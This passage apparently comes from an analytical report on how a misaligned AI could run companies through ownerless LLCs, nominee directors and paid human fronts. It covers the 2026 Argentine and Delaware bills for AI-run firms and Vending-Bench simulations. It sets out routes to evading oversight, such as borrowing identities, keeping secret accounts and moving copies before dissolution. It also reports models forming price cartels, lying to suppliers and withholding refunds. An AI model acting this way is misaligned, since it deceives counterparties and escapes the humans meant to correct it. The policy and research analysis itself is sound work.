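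LoPucki goes too far when he treats an AI-controlled company as nearly immune to the law. Imprisonment can't deter software, but by his own account the company still risks the resources it spends on a crime. An AI that needs money for its plans has reason to avoid conduct that would lead a court to freeze its account. It also depends on humans for physical work, and the state can imprison them. If an accountant refuses to sign a false return because she fears prison, her refusal can stop the AI.

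LoPucki doubts that governments will close the gap, because they compete to register companies and earn fees from doing so. These fees and related taxes made up 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that demanded more information would lose customers to states that didn't, while many of the harms would occur elsewhere.

He formed a company in Delaware to see what the state would accept. BA 230 Corporation had no board of directors, and its founding document put an LLC in charge instead. Delaware granted the charter, accepted an annual report that named no director, and still listed the company in good standing in August 2017.

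*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) describes how several states have since made their laws more hospitable to automated firms. Wyoming brought DAOs, real versions of the programs in Critch's fast story, under its LLC law in 2021. *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023) reports that the move drew widespread criticism and led legislators in other states to introduce similar bills. More recent bills in Delaware and Argentina deal with companies run by AI.

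The states have behaved much as LoPucki predicted, but Congress has not. In 2018 he cited an estimate that a federal bill on company ownership had a 1 percent chance of passing, and Congress passed a version of it less than three years later.

### Where a human still has to appear

That law, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, required most small companies from January 2024 to identify their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The reports had to cover every human who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. LoPucki had argued that a rule of this kind would force an ownerless company either to admit that no human controlled it or to commit fraud by naming one.

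Most companies no longer face this choice, because in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state must still report, but not owners who are US persons. A pair of ownerless LLCs formed in Minnesota would have no federal ownership report to file. Competition between the states did not stop Congress from acting, but the Treasury later removed most of the protection without Congress repealing the act.

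A Delaware corporation must also have a registered agent, who receives legal papers on its behalf at an address in the state, and must give that agent the name and telephone number of a human contact. LoPucki observes that a professional agent may serve thousands of companies and that the contact can be someone hired for the purpose. Neither has to know who controls the company. Courts can send legal papers to the company through them, but they don't supervise it.

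A US company also needs a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service to hire staff and, usually, to open a bank account. The application must name a "responsible party", someone who controls or manages the company and its money. Since 2019 the responsible party has had to be a human unless the applicant is a government body. An AI that filled in the form honestly for an ownerless company might have nobody to name, since a clerk who only follows the AI's instructions doesn't control the money.

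Banks ask more about who owns and runs a company. Under a Treasury rule that took effect in 2018, a bank that opens an account for an LLC must generally identify each human who owns 25 percent or more of it. The bank must also identify one human with significant responsibility for managing the LLC, such as a chief executive, and verify the identities of all these people. Many ordinary companies have no 25 percent owner, for instance because five partners each hold a fifth, so leaving that part of the form blank isn't alarming, but the bank still requires a manager. An AI could hire someone and give her that title, though the bank may ask what work she does, and it can turn away any customer whose answers don't satisfy it.

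Identity checks have often worked badly in practice. LoPucki reports J.C. Sharman's experiments on how easily a stranger could obtain an anonymous company. Sharman and his colleagues sent 7,462 requests to 3,773 company formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman bought a Nevada corporation whose founding papers did not mention him, then opened an online account for it with one of the five largest US banks. The bank accepted a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

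Sharman ran these tests before the 2018 rule, so an AI might find it harder to get an account today. Even before the rule, the careless American bank required a real man's licence. An AI would have to borrow a human's identity or forge one. LoPucki thinks forged identities are a poor basis for a business, because they can always be discovered and business partners expect to meet the same person again.

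An AI could try to avoid banks by using Bitcoin, as Bayern first imagined. This would be enough for a small online service that buys computing power and sells storage, but not for a company like Quillback, whose hospital customers want to pay by bank transfer and whose employees want ordinary wages. Anyone it relied on to exchange its bitcoin for dollars might also ask about its owners.

### Owners on paper

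Because so many of these checks require a human name, an AI might prefer a human owner. Bayern notes that software can do a great deal through a passive legal person who merely consents or doesn't object. The owner can be someone who knows about the arrangement and takes a fee, or someone like Dana, who believes she is running an ordinary business.

A paid owner has power over the AI. If Dana is the only member of Quillback's LLC and it has a standard operating agreement, she can quickly rewrite the agreement, dismiss the AI and keep the money. Bayern calls this arrangement fragile for the same reason. He proposes keeping the human owners but making it practically impossible for them to act.

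In his most extreme example, a founder recruits 1,000 members, mostly at random and from many different places, and pays each a small sum. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to consent to any new decision. The founder then pays 20 members to vote against everything, which leaves at most 980 possible votes in favour, so the members cannot interfere. A simpler arrangement would have four sympathisers and require all of them to consent before anyone overruled the program, so a single loyal member could protect it from the other three.

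An AI can also control a company's human directors through another company that holds a majority of the shares. In Delaware, a majority shareholder can generally replace directors at any time by signing a document. LoPucki describes a trade in "nominee directors", who lend their names to companies and follow their clients' instructions. Newspaper reporters found two individuals who were each listed as director of more than 4,000 companies. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interests, but nobody can seriously consider the interests of 4,000 companies. An AI could email instructions to such a director without revealing that it is an AI.

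Human fronts are less useful to an AI once police investigate. LoPucki cites a report on corrupt officials' use of companies, in which investigators said that front men usually give up, confess and cooperate. An ownerless company has no such person to question. A deceived owner can't confess to a plan she doesn't know about, but she can give investigators her passwords and permission to examine the accounts. She can also order the AI to stop, and it would expose itself by disobeying.

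So ownerless status would do little to help an AI get started. A company with a cooperative owner can sign the same contracts as an ownerless one, and it will have less trouble with banks. Having no owner helps later, when the company is rich and someone has a reason to take it back. Dana might become suspicious. She might sell the company, go bankrupt or die, and the next owner could prefer a different AI or want to close the business and spend the money. If Dana had already left the company, none of these changes in her life could remove the AI.

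But an ownerless company may also be easier for a state to seize. If two LLCs own only each other, no human shareholder would lose her savings, so other owners would have less reason to fear that their companies would be seized next. Employees, lenders and customers might still protest, but a court could keep the business running for them by selling it to a human owner.

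## Draft laws for and against companies run by AI

Bayern and LoPucki looked for gaps in statutes that legislators wrote for businesses run by people. In 2026 two governments proposed changing company law specifically to accommodate AI. Argentina's government sent its Senate a bill for companies with no staff, and Delaware's Secretary of State backed a new kind of company with an AI as its manager. Other American states have declared that an AI can never be a legal person. Politicians and reporters have made the Argentine and Delaware plans sound more radical than their texts are.

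### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government sent its bill to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law to the Senate at the end of May 2026. The business daily El Cronista explained that the existing law has no concept of a company without persons. A company's members must be humans, or companies that humans represent.

The bill introduces the "automated company", which does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* quotes the definition. It doesn't mention owners, so a car park with an automatic barrier, a sophisticated pricing program and one human shareholder might qualify.

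The company pays for any damage its systems cause out of its own assets. If the damage exceeds those assets, the victims lose the difference unless they can show that a human was also at fault.

Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text went further and allowed AI agents to sit on a company's board in place of humans, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports. The agents would make the decisions but would still not be legal persons, so the company would hold the rights and property.

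The bill also covers DAOs, the software-governed organisations that Wyoming brought under its LLC law in 2021. Participants in an Argentine DAO would hold digital tokens instead of shares, and a protocol would make the decisions. The DAO would have full legal personality and limited liability.

Milei's public description of his bill went further than the bill itself. In the Financial Times on 3 June, he and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, promised a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could own as well as operate, with human shareholders optional. The DAO comes closest to this description, but lawyers who analysed the draft found that a DAO would still need humans, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). It would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a human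 promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever the rules against money laundering apply.

Of these three, the compliance officer would be the greatest risk to a misaligned AI, because her job is to ask, from inside the company, where the money comes from. The promoter's liability attaches to the company's earliest obligations, when it is small and has done little. The legal representative could be a hired signatory, much like the nominee directors LoPucki described.

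The bill met resistance because it would allow automated companies with no humans responsible for them. Committee debate resumed on 11 August after a long pause, as Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026). That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that her side would amend the bill so that every automated company had humans who answered for it. A separate bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, on the website of the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes "human responsibility", and its listed subjects include the identification of beneficial owners.

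In October the government's bill was still before the Senate. The Buenos Aires researchers warned that people have less reason to supervise an AI when they are too far removed from the consequences of its decisions. Bullrich's amendment would help with this if it put the responsible human's own money or liberty at risk. If the final law only requires that a person be named, an AI can pay someone for the use of their name.

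### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal began with a 2025 resolution of its legislature. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that it had formed a subcommittee to draft a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents in corporate governance. A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which approved firms may test a product under relaxed rules, for a limited time and with official supervision.

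Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the result publicly in July 2026, in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems. They argued that businesses run by AI are coming anyway, that a recognised legal form would make an AI's conduct visible and give victims someone to sue, and that a ban would drive the activity abroad or onto anonymous networks.

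The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC and conduct its business, and a single member would take the profits. The definitions allow a human to be a member, but only an organisation formed in Delaware can apply to the sandbox. Dana would therefore have to put her existing company forward as the member, and that company would form a new one with the compulsory label "AIC" in its name, such as Quillback AIC.

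The member chooses the AI agent, may retrain it and can read all the company's records. Under the draft, the company owns the assets, and only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. If a customer refused to pay, the agent would have to ask the member to sue. *'Not putting brakes on'*, a report by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, instead said that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits.

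The draft also blocks one way to create an ownerless firm. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and another AIC can't be its member, so two AICs can't own each other. However, an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, and the draft doesn't require an application to name the applicant's owners. If Bayern is right that two ordinary LLCs can form an ownerless loop, one of them could own an AIC. The officials who admit applicants could and should ask who owns them.

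The draft also leaves a gap in the member's right to close the company whenever it likes. That right isn't on the list of terms that an AIC's operating agreement may not change. Dana's company could apparently give up that right and leave itself with an AI manager it could not easily stop.

#### Capital and records

The member isn't liable for the AIC's debts as long as the AIC is "adequately capitalized". This means the company can pay its debts as they fall due and has enough capital for its kind of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. If the minimum were $1 million and Quillback AIC owed $3 million, it would need more than $4 million in assets, with at least $1 million of it in cash or something close to cash. The member has to top up the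 capital when it runs low, and creditors can enforce that duty.

The member also loses its protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or if it lets the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez left the last exception out of their article, though it gives the member the best reason to keep monitoring the AIC.

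These rules protect creditors. They put no ceiling on how rich an AIC may become, and the draft doesn't mention political donations.

The draft requires the AI to document every action in a signed record. Ordinary law often depends on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to prove for software. The draft therefore presumes that the AI knows whatever it can derive from its training and that it intended any consequence a prudent human would have foreseen. An AI that sells faulty scheduling software to a hospital, for example, could not escape a fraud claim merely because nobody can prove what it knew or intended.

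But the AI writes its own log. The Canadian law firm Fasken, in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), points to recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs, and asks how anybody could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. The draft requires the member to keep the records for two years after the test and show them to officials on request, but it doesn't require an independent copy of the bank's or the customers' side of each deal. Fasken also says that developers must build limits into the AI before it starts work, and that the AI checks these limits before each act. The June draft has no such requirement, so Fasken may be describing a later version or the framework that Norm Ai is developing with industry.

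#### Getting in and being thrown out

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may form an AIC. Its members include the Secretary of State, who chairs it, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, and four lawyers and technologists appointed by the governor. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. An applicant may ask for exemptions from almost any Delaware rule, though the agency that enforces the rule can refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply.

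The AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) gave the exception as financial services, which is much broader. Delaware law defines banking for this purpose as taking deposits or issuing paper that circulates as money, so an AIC could apparently still invest, trade shares or lend out its own funds, as Quillback did to its hospitals. The subcommittee named financial technology among the fields it hopes to attract. But the draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines to exclude individual humans, so Quillback AIC could sell to a hospital but not to a patient.

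The draft gives the state more power to stop an AIC than the publicity describes. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that officials could suspend a company and ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. Under the draft, the Secretary of State can order immediate dissolution herself if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the law or is about to do something harmful to the state's interests. The participant can appeal to the committee she chairs, whose decision is final. Creditors and the Attorney General can also ask the court to dissolve an AIC that acts unlawfully or runs short of capital.

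Each test lasts at most 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it starts, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless legislators extend it. Legislators also reserve the right to amend or repeal the act at any time.

A misaligned AI would therefore probably not pick an AIC if it were free to choose. An ordinary LLC with an inattentive owner would give it the same power to contract without a log, committee, warning label or closing date. The larger risk is that the trial succeeds commercially and legislators drop the safeguards when they make the form permanent. Delaware has a financial motive to do that. Fasken reports that companies' fees and taxes bring the state over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that the Secretary of State has named revenue from AICs as part of the reason for the plan. LoPucki warned about this competition for fees. At the draft's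 annual tax of $1,000, though, Delaware would need two million AICs to raise another $2 billion.

#### Mr Comer's letter

In late October 2026 James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' main investigative committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from "responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He asked the administration for all its documents on the plan by 9 November. Meyer said that an election was five days away and that the state would wait for the politics to calm down.

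Comer also asked about Norm Ai's role. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. A lawyer at the firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*. The firm replied that practising lawyers have always helped write the state's company statutes.

Delaware's legislators were divided too. State Representative Frank Burns thought the liability shield would encourage people to use riskier models. He also thought the letter itself endangered Delaware, because Congress could take company law away from the states. At the end of November the bill was pending, with the legislature due to return in January 2027. It needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a new tax.

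### States that say no

At least three states have enacted the opposite policy. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather, because legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about AI.

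None of these laws would stop Quillback, because the company is the legal person and Dana's AI only operates it. They probably wouldn't stop a Delaware AIC from doing business in Utah either, because Delaware would give personhood to the company and leave the AI as its manager.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Whatever an AI appears to own would belong to the humans or organisations responsible for it. Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill.

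A ban on AIs holding company office would prevent an Ohio firm from naming an AI as its manager, but it would have much less effect on a firm where a human keeps the title and the AI does the work. Dana could remain Quillback's manager on paper, approve whatever the AI suggests and still comply with the letter of the law. A prosecutor might argue that the AI had become the manager in substance, but would have to show how decisions were really made, and most directors already take advice from software. The ban might also not apply to companies formed in other states, because of the internal affairs doctrine.

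The bans would bar an AI from owning property in its own name, which is the least likely first step for a misaligned AI. They have more value later, if an AI's company has become rich and its lawyers ask a court to recognise the AI as the owner. A judge in Idaho has clear grounds to refuse. Ohio's property rule would also give the state a simple way to trace assets to a human it can question. A law that covered companies an AI merely runs would have to regulate control, for example by requiring a human to understand and approve large payments, and someone would have to check that this happened.

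### Harari against Milei

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times. According to a column in Daily Maverick, Harari argued that personhood would give an AI access to the financial, economic and political systems. He said that no human could be held accountable if something went wrong, and that the threat of prison, which restrains human executives, would not deter a machine. He feared an "AI-state" whose inhabitants would be ruled by non-human corporations. Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as the ancestor of his plan, and Harari replied that the company had also burned down a port and ruled the region as a private empire.

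Milei responded that a legal category would make AI-run firms easier to govern, because the authorities could monitor, fine, disable or dissolve a registered entity, or seize its assets. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley disliked Milei's deregulation but found this argument persuasive. He wrote that there is nobody to summon if an unregistered agent empties someone's account.

Harari's point about prison has the same limit as LoPucki's, because a fine still sets back an AI that needs money for its plans. Personhood would also add less access than he suggests, since an AI can already use banks and courts through a company with a human owner. But personhood would remove the human who could go to prison, and who might refuse an order or talk to the police. A law can recognise automated companies and still require such a person, as Bullrich proposed.

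Milei's reply depends on a misaligned AI choosing to register its company, but an AI with something to hide can run an ordinary company in a human's name instead. The argument works better for careless or faulty AI systems, whose owners have no reason to avoid the register and would like to limit their liability.

He also assumes that the state will use its powers. Milei's government wants to attract AI firms to Argentina with a low corporate tax and a promise not to regulate AI, but monitoring those firms would require inspectors who understand the technology. A government that had built its economic policy around these companies might also be slow to use its power to dissolve a large one, especially if the firm supplied much of the country's tax revenue. Nothing in the bill requires such a delay, and a different president could act much faster.

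### Giving an AI something to lose

Milei wants firms run by AI to be registered so that the state can punish them. Salib and Goldstein also defend legal rights for AI, but they want an AI to own things so that it prefers peace.

They start from a simple game between humans and a capable misaligned AI. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. Humans attack by switching the AI off or retraining it to want something else, and the AI attacks by disabling the humans who could do this. Both would be better off if neither attacked, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the likely result is conflict.

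A promise of peace between humans and an AI would not prevent conflict, since no court could enforce it. Ordinary contracts are easier to trust because each is small and the parties can repeat them. If the AI sells a week's work and humans pay for it, both gain and can try a bigger deal the next week. After many such deals, either side would lose a valuable trading relationship by attacking the other. Property rights let the AI keep its pay, and the right to sue lets it recover anything taken from it.

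This requires an AI that values trade because it cares about the future and has goals that more resources would help with. It must also gain more from continued trade than from taking everything. An AI like Quillback's might trade while it is weak but reconsider once it becomes strong, which is why Salib and Goldstein attach duties to the rights.

It also requires the state to punish an AI that breaks the rules and to resist the temptation to seize the savings of one that follows them. If the AI expects the government to take its savings as soon as they become large, it has nothing to protect by behaving well.

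Delaware's AIC would be a poor trial of this idea. The AI owns nothing, and when the company closes, the remaining assets go to the member. The Secretary of State can order a dissolution because of something she expects to happen. Each test also has a closing date known in advance, which is known to undermine cooperation in repeated games, because neither side has a future to protect in the last round and so neither has much reason to behave in the round before. These features make the AIC easier to stop, but they also mean that an AI manager's good conduct during the test would be weak evidence of how it would behave with wealth of its own.

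### The A-corp, and the question of which AI did it

A state that wants to reward or punish an AI has to identify which one, and this is hard because a single model may run as thousands of copies, which can appear, merge and vanish in minutes. If one copy defrauds a customer, deleting it changes almost nothing, and it's not obvious that the other copies should be held responsible.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which Salib and Goldstein wrote with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, proposes counting companies rather than AIs. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Anyone harmed could sue the A-corp and trace its human owners through a register.

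The proposal is also meant to give AIs a reason to form stable units. The AIs that run an A-corp share its bank account, so each has an interest in keeping out any AI that would spend the money on something else. Over time, the argument goes, the AIs in each A-corp would have similar goals, and the A-corp would respond to fines and lawsuits as if it were one agent.

The A-corp scheme is a good answer to the problem of copies, because a court can find a company's assets however many programs it runs. But if the AIs in an A-corp admit only others that share their aims, a misaligned group would gather misaligned colleagues and exclude any that might report them. The scheme would make such a group easier to sue, but perhaps more united. Like Milei's proposal, it also depends on the AIs doing their business through the registered company, though some might do better by keeping a secret second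 account.

Human ownership is supposed to limit the damage, since owners can replace the managers or close the firm. Dana had that power at Quillback but didn't use it, because she didn't know anything was wrong.

### Dissolving a company and switching off an AI

One objection to AI personhood is that it would protect the AI from being turned off. If an AI had a human being's right to life, turning it off could count as killing, and its lawyers might ask a court to forbid it. One reply, from October 2026, is that corporate personhood creates no such problem. States create companies and may dissolve them, and dissolving a company isn't considered murder. An AI with a company's legal status would therefore remain as easy to end as any other company.

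This is largely right as a point of law. Delaware's draft makes the power explicit, and a company has no general right to continue to exist. The argument does answer people who think any form of personhood must include human rights.

The argument is weaker on safety, because the company and the AI are separate. A court that dissolves Quillback closes its accounts and sells its property. But the AI is a set of files, and there may be copies on servers that another firm rents. Dissolving Quillback doesn't affect those copies unless somebody finds them.

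Delaware's drafters seem to have noticed this. Each applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent at the end of the test, or sooner if officials revoke its permission. But the oath comes from the member, and an honest member can be wrong about whether it can terminate the agent. WHYY reports that AI companies have disclosed dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, including escapes from the sealed computing environments meant to contain them. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's sandbox subcommittee, replied that his sandbox is a set of legal rules, and that the two kinds of sandbox differ as a fire code differs from a firewall. He said nobody suggests scrapping the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. But fire codes aren't designed for something that deliberately tries to escape, as a misaligned AI might.

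The dissolution argument also depends on the state being willing to dissolve the firm. If a region's hospitals relied on the firm, as they did on Quillback, a judge would more likely look for a buyer first, and the AI would have until the sale to move its money and copies elsewhere.

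## Simulations of AI systems running a business

An AI that controls a company still has to make money with it. Researchers have mostly tested this ability in simulations, where the customers and money are invented. The best known is Vending-Bench, from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) notes that the simulation also tests the ability to acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI.

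### One vending machine

The AI in the original test is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It can search the web, send email, check its balance and take notes. For physical work, such as filling the machine, it gives instructions to a second program that stands in for a human helper. To buy stock it emails wholesalers, and another language model writes their replies.

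The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a soda normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. If the AI charges $2.20, which is 10 percent more, sales fall by 15 percent to 8.5 cans. The formula then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

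A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the AI failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the AI's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the nine models, averaging $2,218 over five runs. One human, who worked through the same interface for five hours, finished with $844, and only one other model averaged more than that human's score. Claude's worst run ended at $476 with no sales.

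Most of the failed runs went wrong in the same way. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the model assumed the goods had already arrived, though they were due later in the day. The helper program then reported that there was nothing to put in the machine. A human would have checked again in the afternoon, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily ultimatums with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

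Backlund and Petersson found almost no relation between the day a model's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling (a correlation of 0.167), so the limit on how much of its own history a model can read at once probably doesn't explain the failures. In a separate experiment with one small model, a larger memory made the results worse.

### From $500 to $15,000

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and is scored only on the final bank balance. It is also harder, because suppliers overcharge, swap the goods or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly.

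Scores on the new version rose quickly during 2026. In February, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, and by late September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. The line Andon Labs fitted through the successive records rises by $822 a month.

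The best models' performance no longer collapses halfway through the simulated year. According to Andon Labs, they keep using their tools at a steady rate and get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. Weaker models make more ordinary business mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, trusted its suppliers too much and paid one that had already gone out of business.

A good human would still do far better, if Andon's own estimate is right. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, puts that estimate at roughly $63,000 a year for a strong human strategy. GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of this. If the record keeps rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though a linear trend based on about a year of results is a poor guide to the next five. The $63,000 is also calculated from a strategy, while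 the human result of $844 in the first version came from a person who did the task.

The scores leave out the cost of running the AI, which would matter to an AI that had to pay for its own servers, as Quillback's did. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for one simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, whose average score was $14,428. Subtracting the fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

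### What the models did to win

In Vending-Bench Arena, several AIs run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but Andon scores each on its own balance. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, and bottled water went up to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that had run short.

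The model also treated customers and suppliers badly. Inc. reports that it promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay, and that its review of the year listed unpaid refunds among its successful strategies. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the model also got a 40 percent discount from a supplier by falsely claiming to buy from no one else.

Anthropic's later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels and no detected deception, but lower earnings. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form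 cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many messages, so it had more chances to propose a cartel.

In one of its plans, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This resembles the takeover stories more than any cartel does. Quillback gained similar power over its hospitals, but they could not easily have replaced its software, whereas the operator of one vending machine can find another wholesaler by email.

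Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It paid out $8.54 in refunds over the six games. It finished behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a final balance of about $7,000 compared with about $7,400, according to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed.

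The September results make it hard to argue that dishonesty increases a model's balance. The balances are averages from runs in which each model played alone, while the conduct column also covers Arena play.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
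| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes and proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 clearly lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower figures were what its last distributor had charged.

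These lies may well have saved money on particular orders. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most without telling any, so a misaligned AI that avoided lying to stay out of trouble might not give up much profit.

### What the prompt asked for

The instructions tell each model that its "primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance" and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year". *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report, quotes stronger wording, that the AI should do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance".

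A model that cheats a supplier after reading these instructions may think its developers want it to, so the cheating is weak evidence that the model has a hidden goal of its own. It is better evidence of how much weight the model gives to honesty and the law when nobody mentions them, and models differ a great deal in this. Repeating the task with an explicit order to obey the law would help to distinguish a model that misreads its instructions from one that ignores them.

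A misaligned AI in a real company would not need such a prompt, because its own goal would give it a reason to want money. It might still behave better than these models did. The simulated business has a known closing date, like a Delaware AIC, so the model has little reason to protect its reputation towards the end. An AI that planned to trade for decades would lose much more if its suppliers found out that it had invented quotes.

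### High prices without an agreement

Competing AIs can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. This is harder for authorities to stop, since competition law mostly punishes agreements.

Earlier research, summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), showed that relatively simple learning programs can collude on prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with language models, which set prices round after round in simulated markets with only a few sellers. Without being told to collude, the models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, partly because they avoided price cuts that might start a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour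 in auctions.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) extended the question to firms that sell several products and choose how much of each to produce, with total supply determining the price. The models divided the market between them. Real firms may also specialise because each is better at making a particular product, so a divided market is a less clear sign of collusion than a high price.

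How long sellers can keep prices high together depends on how many there are and how patient they are. Suppose they share a profit of 100 a week while prices stay high. With two sellers, each gets 50. If one slightly undercuts the other, it takes nearly the whole 100 for one week, and then a price war leaves both with no profit. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Keeping prices high is worth 50/(1 − *d*) to each seller, which is at least the 100 from undercutting when *d* is 0.5 or more. With *n* sellers the condition becomes *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, so ten sellers need a *d* of at least 0.9. An AI with long-term plans could be very patient, but it would need its rivals to be patient too.

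*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes in its review of the research that most experiments have only two sellers, the easiest case for collusion. It also describes a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The effect therefore also occurs outside simulations, though raising petrol prices in one town is far more limited than an economy-wide cartel.

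Collusion matters for the third step, accumulating capital, because an AI's rivals won't compete its profits away if all of them learn to avoid price wars. It is much less relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would side with one another against humans, because the models that joined cartels in the Arena were each trying to increase their own balance, and Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals.

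### What a simulated market leaves out

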